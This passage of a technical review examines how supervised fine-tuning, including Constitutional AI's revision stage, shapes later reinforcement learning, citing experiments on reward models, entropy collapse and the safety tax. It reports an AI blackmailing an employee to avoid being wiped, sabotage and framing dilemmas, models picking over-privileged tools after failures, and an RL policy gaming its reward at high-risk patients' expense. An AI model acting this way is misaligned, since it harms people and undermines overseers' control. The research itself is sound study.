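| Accuracy on the public dataset's answers | 63.0% | 76.2% |
| Variance of the reward over the starting policy's answers | 0.630 | 0.314 |

Each reward model was better at judging the kind of text it had trained on. The one matched to the policy also spread its scores more widely over the policy's answers, which gives reinforcement learning larger differences to learn from. Across the experiment, the variance of these scores correlated at 0.83 with the gain in the true reward after one pass of training.

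Accuracy alone was a poor guide to how quickly a reward model would improve the policy. The team also built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave all answers nearly the same score, and it improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate models did. They proved, for a simplified policy, that different starting policies can need different reward models. These results support Anthropic's suspicion, though the prompts were general requests and the policy was about one-twentieth the size of Anthropic's largest.

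The reward model's lineage and training prompts also have to match the policy's. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter starting policy. Most decent reward models gave similar results, but performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different branch of the model family or had trained on different prompts, even if it scored near the top of the benchmark. Anthropic's harm comparisons used red-team prompts that also appeared in reinforcement learning, so its prompts at least partly matched.

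The match between the preference model's training data and the policy's answers can't last, because reinforcement learning changes the policy. Suppose SL-CAI is 30% harmless and the policy later reaches 95%. Two answers sampled from the later policy are both harmless 90% of the time, but only 9% of the harm-related pairs used to train the preference model had two harmless answers. The preference model therefore has to make its finest distinctions where it has the least data. This can lead to overoptimization, also called Goodharting.

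*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces overoptimization to this shift and shows that even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy may not lead to the best policy. It proposes retraining the reward model partway through, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current answers. But reweighting can't supply judgments about answers the starting policy never wrote. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead reports that continually adapting the reward model to the policy's latest answers sped up training on a set of safety prompts.

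The more direct remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the current policy's answers and train a new preference model. Anthropic had done this in its earlier RLHF project. When the number of comparisons was held equal, crowdworkers preferred a policy trained with comparisons that included later policies' answers over one trained with only older comparisons.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that in simulations, overoptimization shrinks with each round, though the gains level off after about three rounds. Restarting every round from the base policy was most robust but left less room to optimize. With these restarts, a good starting policy would help in every round. AI feedback makes new rounds cheaper, but the 2022 method, as described, uses only one set of AI comparisons.

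### Three meanings of "on-policy"

People call training "on-policy" for different reasons, and Constitutional AI meets some of the conditions better than others.

| What "on-policy" can mean | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|
| The supervised training text is close to what the learner would write | Partly: a helpful-only model wrote the revisions, and a related pre-trained model learned from them |
| The comparisons behind the reward use the starting policy's answers | Yes for the 182,831 comparisons about harm, no for the 135,296 about helpfulness |
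| Reinforcement learning updates use the current policy's answers | Yes |

Wang and colleagues use the term only for data from the current policy or a very recent version of it, and call data from a fixed dataset "offline". By their definition, fine-tuning on stored revisions is offline no matter which model wrote them.

The conditions are independent of one another. In Zhang's replication, the fine-tuned model wrote the pairs for DPO, so the comparisons matched the starting policy, but the set stayed fixed throughout training. Hugging Face's pairs of drafts and revisions came from a different model.

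The benefits also differ. Fine-tuning on text close to what the model would write itself should change the model less. Training the preference model on comparisons of the starting policy's answers makes the reward more reliable at the start of reinforcement learning. Sampling from the current policy keeps each update focused on its current outputs. Evidence that self-written text changes the model less is therefore not evidence that the preference model will score the policy's answers accurately, or vice versa.

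### When fine-tuning narrows the choice too far

Supervised fine-tuning can also make exploration worse, because the training that makes a reasoned refusal common makes other answers rare, including some that may be better. Suppose the fine-tuned policy gives one stock refusal 99% of the time and a more thoughtful answer the other 1%. This policy is safe, but the thoughtful answer is as hard to find as a harmless answer was for the original 1% policy. With a 0/1 reward for thoughtful answers, the standard deviation of the reward is again 0.10.

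In a graph reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that a model's KL divergence from the data kept falling during supervised training while its coverage sometimes got worse. KL divergence averages over all answers, but coverage depends on the rare ones, so a model can get better at typical answers while losing unusual good ones. Choosing the saved model with the lowest KL divergence also gave worse best-of-$N$ results than a selection method designed for coverage. A falling loss in the supervised stage therefore doesn't guarantee a better starting policy for reinforcement learning, where a related drop in variety can lead to entropy collapse.

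Anthropic's procedure had some protection against this. If a prompt has one target answer, the supervised loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on that answer, but with four different targets, it is lowest when each gets a quarter. The helpful-only model sampled its revisions at a temperature of 1, so it chose words in proportion to their probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely ones. Bai and colleagues also drew the principles at random to add variety. For example, one principle might push a revision toward empathy and another toward language suitable for children. They did not measure how much variety this added.

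The protection may have been weaker than one would expect from the number of revisions. Each revision rewrote the one before it, and in the grocery-theft example all four were much the same refusal. Four separate drafts, each revised under its own principle, would probably have differed more for a similar amount of computation. If the training set kept only the final revisions, as parts of the 2022 paper suggest, each red-team prompt had only one target response, so any variety had to come from differences between prompts.

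## Experiments that change where reinforcement learning starts

To show that a supervised stage helps later reinforcement learning, researchers need to run the same reinforcement learning, with the same reward, from at least two starting policies. Anthropic's 2022 training curves can't show this, because the starting policy and the reward both changed. Several experiments from 2026 come closer to this design, though most train models to use tools or solve math problems.

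In those areas a supervised start is already common. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys models that search the web over many steps, and reports that most training pipelines begin with a small set of worked examples, mainly to teach the model how to call its tools. A model that can't format a search request gets no results and earns no reward, however good its plan is. Declining a request takes only ordinary text, so if a supervised stage helps harmlessness training, it has to help in some other way.

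### Four versions of a small Claude model

In the experiment closest to the original question, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) wanted to fix "agentic misalignment", in which a model working with tools harms someone to protect its goals or itself. In one fictional test, the model reads company emails and learns that the company is about to wipe it and that the employee in charge is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter post about the same research, *Teaching Claude why*.

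The team prepared four versions of a model in the Haiku class, Anthropic's smaller size:

| Version | Documents about the constitution | Supervised chat data |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Generic, mostly harmless tasks such as math and coding |
| Documents only | Yes | The same generic data |
| Documents and harmlessness | Yes | High-quality answers about harmlessness |
| Documents and values | Yes | High-quality answers about the model's own values and beliefs |

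The documents imitate ordinary web text, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts and short stories, and portray an AI that follows Anthropic's constitution. Claude wrote them, and the smaller model learned from them by predicting the next word, as in pre-training. All four versions then went through the same reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness.

During the run, the researchers tested each version on blackmail and similar dilemmas and on its grasp of the constitution, and they ran an automated assessment of its general behavior. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout. According to Anthropic, they stayed ahead in showing admirable behavior as well as in avoiding bad behavior.

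Kutasov and colleagues go further and say that the supervised preparation "interacts positively" with reinforcement learning, which would mean that a well-prepared model gains more from the same training. The shorter post reports only that the lead persisted. Even this weaker claim answers a real worry about the supervised stage, that reinforcement learning might override its effects and leave every model behaving the same way.

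Supervised training can open a large gap between models before reinforcement learning begins. In supervised runs, a large set of documents with many positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Reinforcement learning from an ordinary start seems unlikely to close such a gap. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a Haiku-class model, the misalignment rate fell only slightly and leveled off early. This plateau suggests that the starting policy can affect the result of training as well as its speed, at least in situations unlike the training environments. Most of Anthropic's harmlessness environments at the time of Claude 4 were plain chats, while the blackmail test gives the model tools and has it act on its own.

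As a test of Constitutional AI, the experiment lacks the closest match to SL-CAI, a version trained on the high-quality answers but not the documents. The best substitute is to compare the two versions trained on the documents, one with generic chat data and the other with chat data about harmlessness. The baseline also received no extra training to make up for the documents it missed, one set of which exceeded 300 million tokens.

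### What rewriting the answers added

Anthropic's most efficient supervised data, the "difficult advice" data, came from a loop much like the one it used in 2022. In these conversations, the user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much network capacity automated defenses should be able to disrupt without human approval. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and improved the questions, then drafted answers under added instructions to follow the constitution. A fresh copy of the model then read each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow that part more closely.

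The researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on this data and on several alternatives. They then measured how often it made the harmful choice in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Supervised data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the test, keeping only answers that resist the temptation | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers sampled under instructions about honesty, rules and human oversight | 3% |
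| The same method with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewriting of answers | 19% |
| Difficult advice, without the improvement of questions | 2% |
| Difficult advice, complete | About 1% |

The advice data barely changed the rate without the final rewriting. After that step, 3 million tokens of it had as much effect as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that closely resembled the test. Improving the questions made no clear difference.

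The weak result in the table's second row is surprising because the model behaves well in every example. Kutasov and colleagues think the examples lacked good reasons for that behavior. In one, the model considers a chance to sabotage a competitor and briefly says it won't. With the added instructions, a model in a similar position works through why changing performance data would be falsification, then looks for a proper way to object. The researchers removed the instructions before training, so this was a form of context distillation. The revised responses of 2022 often gave reasons too, which may partly explain why they were useful.

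These percentages come from supervised training alone, so they show how far rewritten answers can shift a starting policy, but not how much of that shift would survive reinforcement learning. The method was closer to literal self-revision than SL-CAI was, since Sonnet 4 wrote the answers, revised them and was trained on them.

### Training on critiques of a model's own mistakes

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison of starting points for reinforcement learning. The task is customer service for an airline and a shop. A small model talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings or orders, and changes them according to written rules.

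Their method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), starts with the small model's own attempts at the training tasks. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, goes through each attempt turn by turn. Where it finds a mistake, it writes a short critique and the action the small model should have taken. In symbols, if $h_t$ is the conversation up to turn $t$ and $a_t$ is the small model's action, the training example is

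$$(q_t, y_t) = \begin{cases} (h_t,\; a_t) & \text{if the action was right} \\ (h_t \circ a_t \circ \rho,\;\; c_t \circ \tilde a_t) & \text{if it was wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $q_t$ is the text the model reads, $y_t$ is the text it learns to write, and $\circ$ joins texts together. The message $\rho$ tells the model that a coach has flagged its last action, $c_t$ is the critique and $\tilde a_t$ the corrected action. Right actions count for only a tenth as much in the loss, but leaving them out altogether lowered the small model's success rate by about 7 points.

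In Constitutional AI, by contrast, the researchers throw away both the draft and the critique. Zeng and colleagues tried that option as well. For Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with 4 billion parameters, the success rates on held-out customer-service tasks were as follows:

| Supervised training | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 47.8% |
| Corrected action only, mistake removed | 52.1% |
| Corrected action only, mistake left in view | 57.6% |
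| Critique only, mistake left in view | 59.3% |
| Critique and corrected action (CAFT) | 60.3% |

Training on corrections alone, with the mistake cut out, is the closest equivalent to the 2022 procedure, and it helped least. Anthropic may therefore have discarded useful training material along with the critiques. But Anthropic's 52B model had only a general principle to guide its critiques, which were often inaccurate, while Gemma had the reference actions and the grading criteria, in effect an answer key. Removing this information lowered success by an average of 7.5 points across three small models, although Nemotron lost only 2.6.

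The team then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning from three starting points: the original Nemotron model, a copy fine-tuned on Gemma's own attempts at the tasks, and the CAFT model. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each task and compares them with one another. In its simplest form, an attempt with reward $r_i$ in a group of $n$ gets the weight

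$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. If 8 of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero.

The CAFT run finished about 5 points ahead of the other two on held-out tasks. It took about 60 steps to match the best score of the run that started from the original model.

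This is the most direct evidence so far that a supervised start can shorten reinforcement learning, but part of the saving arose because the CAFT model was 12.5 points ahead before reinforcement learning began, and the original model needed extra steps to catch up. If the scores before and after can be compared, reinforcement learning closed more than half of that gap.

The figure of 60 steps also excludes the computation needed to prepare the CAFT model, though that amount was probably modest. Starting from the CAFT model saved at most 240 steps of reinforcement learning, or about 123,000 attempts at 512 per step. Related training sets in the same study contained the equivalent of 1,664 attempts, about as many as three steps use. Gemma also had to annotate every turn, but reinforcement learning used Gemma heavily too, to play the customer and judge the results.

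The copy trained on Gemma's attempts began 5.5 points ahead of the original model and earned more reward on the training tasks, but ended up no better on held-out tasks. Zeng and colleagues suspect that it had learned patterns specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement learning then strengthened. Anthropic's 2022 runs also reused fine-tuning prompts in reinforcement learning, but they had hundreds of thousands of prompts, which makes this kind of memorization much less likely.

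The experiment used one small model and 60 held-out tasks, so a 5-point lead amounts to about three tasks. A larger model wrote the critiques, so some of the benefit may come from the smaller model learning what the larger one knew about the tasks. Zeng and colleagues did let Gemma 31B criticize its own attempts, and training on those critiques raised its success rate from 65.1% to 69.4%. However, Gemma still had the answer key, and they did not follow that training with reinforcement learning.

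### Training signals on a constitutional task

Kirkby and O'Neill (2026), in *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, compared several ways of teaching a model a constitution. Both work at Baseten, an AI infrastructure vendor. They applied each method separately to the same starting model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, so the experiment compares supervised training and reinforcement learning as alternatives and doesn't test whether one prepares a model for the other.

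One study used a shortened version of Anthropic's constitution and took training prompts on violence, crime and privacy from a publicly available safety dataset. The model being trained never saw the constitution. One method was similar to the supervised stage of Constitutional AI. The model drafted an answer, a judge criticized it, and the model tried again, for up to three rounds. The model was then fine-tuned on the final answers. Another method was reinforcement learning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring each answer against the constitution.

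In a third method, self-distillation, the model answered without the constitution, and a frozen copy with the constitution in its prompt computed the probability of each token in the answer. Training raised the probability of each token to which the copy gave a higher probability than the model did, and lowered the others. This gave the model feedback on every token of its answers, whereas reinforcement learning gave it one score per answer.

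The test used 50 nonsensical questions on topics far from the training topics, such as how to organize code review once a steadily rising acceptance rate reaches 100%, and checked whether the model noticed the problem. Neither reinforcement learning nor fine-tuning on answers that the model had judged and revised itself improved on the original model. Self-distillation clearly did when the model in training wrote the answers, but not when the copy with the constitution wrote them. On 50 similar questions that did make sense, the self-distilled model was about as helpful as before, so it had not simply learned to reject everything.

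The test contained no harmful requests, so it does not show whether revision and reinforcement learning made the model safer. Training on safety prompts did not transfer to an unrelated kind of honesty. Kutasov and colleagues did get training on rewritten advice to transfer to distant situations, but they used a much larger model, and their data contained long discussions of difficult choices.

### When a supervised start narrows the search

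Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that a supervised start can make reinforcement learning worse. They collected math problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. According to the exploration argument, a supervised start should help most on these problems.

The researchers prepared two kinds of supervised data. One contained complete solutions, mostly written by people, and the other contained the opening of such a solution followed by a correct ending written by the model. They also tried Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), which has no supervised stage. For half of the training problems, POPE puts the opening of the solution in the prompt and asks the model to continue from there. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct endings, and the model never trains on the opening.

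| Training | Hard problems, single attempt | Hard problems, at least one success in 16 | AIME 2025 competition, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Reinforcement learning from the original model | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Supervised, complete solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% |
| Supervised, borrowed opening and own ending | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% |
| POPE | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |

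Qu and colleagues introduce the two supervised rows as supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, but later present reinforcement learning on top of the supervised model as a separate experiment. The low scores in those rows may therefore reflect supervised training alone.

The separate experiment answers the question more directly. Starting from the model trained on borrowed openings and its own endings, reinforcement learning solved fewer hard problems than POPE did, and virtually no more than reinforcement learning from the original model. The supervised start had caused a lasting entropy collapse. For each choice of next token, the entropy is

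$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69 nats, and if one of them has a probability of 99%, it is 0.06. When entropy is low at nearly every token, the attempts at a problem tend to fail together, which under GRPO gives each of them a weight of zero.

Stopping the supervised training early did not solve the problem. Qu and colleagues report that it left a high-entropy model that couldn't reliably write in either its own style or that of the solutions. Rewarding variety directly didn't work either. In runs that started from the original model, an entropy bonus made entropy grow out of control without making more problems solvable.

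This setting is harsher than harmlessness training in two ways. A math problem has one correct answer and the reward gives no partial credit, while a dangerous request has many acceptable replies and a preference model gives graded scores. The supervised training also made three passes over answers to a small set of problems, whereas Anthropic made a single pass over a far larger set in 2022. Still, the collapse happened even though the model had written most of the text in the second supervised set, so self-written data alone doesn't guarantee that a policy will keep its variety.

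POPE also suggests another way to help a model explore. In Constitutional AI, the equivalent would be to include a principle in some of the reinforcement learning prompts and omit it from the others. The policy could then produce reasoned refusals from the beginning without a supervised stage. It is not known whether the habit would carry over to prompts without the principle. A similar transfer occurred in math, but Qu and colleagues found that it was weaker when they told the model not to repeat or refer to the borrowed opening.

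### When reinforcement learning removes safe behavior

A supervised stage can teach the right behavior and reinforcement learning can then undo it. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained MedGemma, a 4-billion-parameter medical model, on simulated decisions about patients. In one task, the model decides whether to refill a prescription. It can ask about kidney function, side effects and other findings before it commits to an action. The reward is

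$$R = U[\mu][a] - 0.03\,n$$

where $U[\mu][a]$ is the value of action $a$ for a patient whose true condition is $\mu$, and $n$ is the number of questions. Each question costs a little, so the model has to learn when it knows enough.

For the supervised stage, a program generated 800 example conversations that follow an ideal procedure or a checklist. Reinforcement learning then used the plain reward, either alone or with a bonus for questions that reduce uncertainty about the patient.

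| Model | Average reward | Average reward, high-risk patients | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After the supervised stage | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| After plain reinforcement learning | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

The supervised stage made the model more careful, which helped the high-risk patients but led it to ask healthy ones unnecessary questions. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward above the original model's, but the high-risk patients did worse than they had with the original model.

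The reward favored this outcome. Only 7 of the 60 test patients were high-risk, so their loss of 0.163 lowered the overall average by just 0.019, while asking 1.5 fewer questions per patient raised it by 0.045. The bonus for informative questions delayed the decline on high-risk patients. At an early checkpoint, the version trained with the bonus still scored 0.205 on them, while the version without the bonus had already dropped to −0.007. By the end of training, the difference was almost gone.

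The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the experiment had only seven high-risk patients and one training run per method. It is also a before-and-after comparison rather than a comparison of starting policies, since Murphy and Saenz ran no reinforcement learning from the original model on this task.

Murphy and Saenz do change the supervised data in their second experiment. In a task about chest and abdominal complaints, they removed some or all of the high-risk examples. When they removed all of them, the model did not choose emergency treatment in any sample, so reinforcement learning would have had no such choices to reinforce. In such cases, they advise adding supervised data before reinforcement learning.

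With 30% of the high-risk examples kept, the model chose emergency treatment in 21% of its sampled conversations. Its typical attempt was poor, but for each of the 14 high-risk test patients, at least one of twelve attempts came close to the ideal procedure, which seems to give reinforcement learning something to build on. Training with the bonus raised the average reward for these patients from −0.285 to 0.092, but only 2 of the 14 still had a near-ideal attempt among twelve. The policy had moved to a mediocre shortcut that was easier to reach, and had largely lost the procedure it was supposed to learn.

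### Gaps that general safety training leaves

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, give a reason to doubt that ordinary safety training alone makes a model a good enough starting policy for reinforcement learning. They tested whether models with several suitable tools choose one with more access than the task requires, such as a tool that opens a whole workspace to answer a question about a calendar. Each of their 544 scenarios offers three tools with limited access and three with broader access, and any of the six can do the task.

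Qwen3-8B used an unnecessarily powerful tool in 64.9% of the scenarios and Llama-3.1-8B in 55.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. Models did this more often after temporary failures such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in another 35 after two less powerful tools had failed. Yang and colleagues found that general safety training did not reliably carry over to tool choice. Prompt instructions helped only a little once tools began to fail, but additional training aimed at the problem reduced it substantially without harming general ability.

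Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis for Claude 4, whose harmlessness training contained almost no tool use. In both cases, the model had learned to behave well in one kind of situation and was tested in another.

This kind of gap doesn't always require a supervised stage. Even Qwen3-8B kept to the modest tools in about a third of the scenarios, so a reward for doing so would have something to reinforce. It would have little or nothing to reinforce in a chatbot that almost never declines with reasons, or in the clinical model that never chose emergency treatment. A developer can check which case applies by sampling the starting policy a dozen times per prompt before running any reinforcement learning, as Murphy and Saenz did.

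### How far the results apply to harmlessness

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome:

| Study | Task | Reward | Source of the supervised data | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Harmlessness | Targets harmlessness | Claude, guided by a constitution | Four starts, same reinforcement learning |
| Zeng and colleagues | Customer service | 1 or 0 at the end | Own attempts, with critiques from a larger model | Three starts, same reinforcement learning |
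| Qu and colleagues | Very hard math | 1 or 0 at the end | Written solutions, some with the model's own endings | Supervised start, original model and POPE |
| Murphy and Saenz | Simulated medical decisions | Graded, minus a cost per question | A program that knows the ideal procedure | Before and after reinforcement learning |

None of these experiments gave the model without a supervised start an equal amount of extra training. The results therefore don't show how a developer should divide a fixed compute budget between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. However, preparing the CAFT model took little compute, which suggests that it would keep its advantage if both models received the same total training.

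The quality of the supervised data seems to have mattered more than how often the model succeeded at the outset. The customer-service model already completed 48% of its tasks, so reinforcement learning had many successes to reinforce from the first step, but the supervised start still saved time. On the hard math problems, success was close to zero and the supervised start didn't help. CAFT's data corrected the model's own mistakes in the situations where it made them, while the math data pushed the model toward a narrow set of solutions. Constitutional AI resembles CAFT in that its revisions fix faults in real drafts. But a helpful-only model wrote those drafts, and the pre-trained model that learned from the revisions might have made different mistakes.

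Reinforcement learning eroded the supervised behavior in the clinical model but preserved it in Claude, and the rewards explain much of the difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, the same goal as its supervised data. The clinical reward favored short conversations, whereas the supervised stage had taught the model to ask more questions.

In the 2022 method, both stages trained the model to be less harmful, so the clinical result gives little reason to expect RL-CAI to become more harmful than SL-CAI, and it didn't. RL could still worsen qualities that the preference model scored poorly or not at all. For example, over-trained RL-CAI models used stock phrases of comfort that the revisions had not taught them.

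## Experiments comparing self-written with borrowed training answers

Safety training often makes a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety, such as math, a loss researchers call the safety tax. One suspected cause is that people or another model usually write the training answers, so the model has to learn an unfamiliar way of writing and reasoning along with the safe behavior. Revised responses might avoid part of the tax because a closely related model wrote them. Bai and colleagues did not compare revised responses with borrowed answers, but several experiments from 2026 compare self-written and borrowed answers using other safety data.

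### Refusals in the model's own words

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models write their own safety data. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the training that teaches it to do so can weaken its earlier safety training. The researchers gave prompts to a frozen copy of the model and put an extra instruction before each harmful one, such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The copy then reasoned about the harmful request and usually declined. Harmless prompts got no extra instruction. The researchers removed answers that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled unsafe and fine-tuned the model on the rest, without the extra instruction.

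This is context distillation with a filter. It tests the principle that a model should learn from its own answers, but it doesn't test Constitutional AI's method of writing those answers, because it has no draft, critique or revision steps.

A short lemma supports the principle. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers before safety training, and let $\alpha$ be the share of its answers that pass the filter. Discarding the other answers and rescaling the rest gives the model's own filtered distribution, $p^+$. For any training target $r$ that contains only passing answers,

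$$D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = -\ln \alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

The first term is the distance required to pass the filter, which is the same for every target. The second term is extra distance, which is zero only when $r = p^+$. The model's own filtered distribution is therefore the closest to the model among all targets that pass the filter. If a model declines a harmful request 1% of the time, the required distance is 4.6 nats, and at 30% it is 1.2 nats. On an ordinary request where 99% of answers pass, it is 0.01 nats, so nearly all the distance that borrowed answers add there is unnecessary.

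With a 0/1 reward, the optimal policy under KL-penalized reinforcement learning also approaches the filtered distribution as the penalty shrinks toward zero, because answers with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. In this idealized case, fine-tuning on filtered self-written answers has the same target policy as reinforcement learning.

ThinkSafe reaches the lemma's optimum only on harmless prompts. On harmful ones, the extra instruction may make some refusals, such as blunt ones, more common than others, which moves the target away from $p^+$. Lee and colleagues proved that ThinkSafe's target is still closer to the model than a teacher's target is if this distortion is smaller than the extra distance that the teacher's answers add on both kinds of prompt.

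They measured the distance indirectly, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among at each step. For Qwen3-1.7B, the perplexity of its own safety data was 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples from a larger model. Perplexity is also low when answers are very uniform, so distance doesn't account for all of this difference.

Sampling without the instruction would avoid the distortion. Lee and colleagues tried this by drawing five answers per prompt and keeping a prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely 30% of the time is kept only about once in 400 tries, so the remaining data mostly covered prompts that the model already declined, and Qwen3-8B became no safer after training on it. Keeping every safe answer would have been a fairer test of the lemma's optimum.

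### Scores with self-written and borrowed data

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with STAR-1 and SafeChain, whose answers came from a much larger DeepSeek model. Their safety average combines harmful-answer rates on three benchmarks with the refusal rate on harmless prompts, so lower is better. The reasoning average covers two math benchmarks, a math competition, and a set of graduate-level science questions. Each cell gives safety first and reasoning second.

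| Model | Before training | Own answers (ThinkSafe) | SafeChain | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 29.7 / 44.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 / 64.9 | 17.4 / 64.4 | 37.6 / 60.9 | 25.6 / 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 4.5 / 78.4 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 19.1 / 67.6 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 |

The smallest model's results fit the theory well. Training on its own answers lowered its reasoning score by one point, while training on SafeChain's lowered it by five and did little for safety. Its own answers also made the model safer without making it refuse everything, since its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 5.2% to 6.4%.

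On Qwen3-8B, all three datasets raised the reasoning score by more than two points, so the borrowed answers had no safety tax, and the advantage of self-written data was in safety. On the DeepSeek model, STAR-1 gave the safest result but lowered the reasoning score by three points. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in size and content as well as in who wrote them. Llama Guard 3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and graded responses to the harmful prompts in the test, which may have helped ThinkSafe.

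A more informative experiment swapped data between two models of similar size. Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B each wrote safety data under the refusal instruction, then trained on the other's data. Both lost reasoning ability. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points, compared with half a point when it trained on its own data. That loss would put it at about 42, well below the 53.8 that the DeepSeek model scored before any safety training, so learning from a weaker model can't fully explain the loss.

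A stronger writer can do harm too. In *Cortex* (2026), a study of how to teach a model new facts, the open model GPT-OSS-20B practiced on answers to a fixed set of questions so that it would keep its older knowledge. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote those answers instead of the model itself, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU was 15.9% instead of 75.8%, and the model also learned the new facts less well. (In the customer-service experiment, too, fine-tuning on a larger model's own attempts brought no lasting gain on held-out tasks.)

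Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO, using a safety classifier for the reward. GRPO took 21.3 hours, about seven times as long as ThinkSafe, which took 3.05 hours including the time to write the data. ThinkSafe's model was safer (29.7 against 37.0, where lower is safer), but GRPO's model scored slightly higher on reasoning (45.7 against 44.0). A variant of ThinkSafe that matched the original model's full token probabilities on harmless prompts nearly closed the reasoning gap, averaging 45.5 on reasoning and 26.4 on safety after 3.45 hours.

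This shows how much a supervised stage can achieve in place of reinforcement learning on a very small model. Lee and colleagues suggest that training on their data first could shorten later reinforcement learning, but they did not test this.

### Rewriting borrowed answers

A model can also produce training data in its own words by paraphrasing examples from another source. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, paraphrase the reasoning and answers in existing safety examples. When a paraphrase failed, for example because the model commented on the task instead of doing it, they used the original text. They then fine-tuned the same model on the resulting data.

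This is closer to revision than ThinkSafe is, because the model rewrites an existing answer. But that answer is already safe, so the rewriting mainly changes its wording. In the next table, higher scores are better on both measures. Before training, the model scored 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
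|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting preserved a lot of reasoning ability with little loss of safety, though every model still reasoned worse than before. The gains were large for DirectRefusal, which repeats a short fixed pattern of thought, and for R1-ACT, whose examples all follow the same three steps. STAR-1 gained only 3.4 points. Some of the benefit may therefore come from breaking up a template, which a paraphrase by any model could do.

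Xie and colleagues measured the model's shift by comparing its answers to math problems before and after training on DirectRefusal. As they increased the unrewritten data from 100 to 600 examples, the answers became less like the original model's and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then kept the total at 600 examples and raised the rewritten share from 0% to 100%. Similarity mostly recovered, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

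Both series include training on 600 unrewritten examples, but accuracy is 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. Either the runs vary a lot or the tests differed. The trends are larger than this discrepancy, but they don't prove that the shift causes the loss of accuracy. A model that has lost the ability to solve a problem will also write a different answer, so low similarity may be a result of the lost ability.

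The model seems to have needed very little data to start refusing. Ten examples from any of the three datasets raised its safety score from 38.3 to between 88 and 98. It needed more data to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. After training on ten examples from R1-ACT, all of them harmful, the model answered only 43.8% of harmless prompts that sounded risky, compared with 81.2% after training on the full set.

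### Forgetting with fixed and fresh answers

The safety tax is a case of forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) compared forgetting under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested each on the tasks it had not trained on, including two sets of safety prompts.

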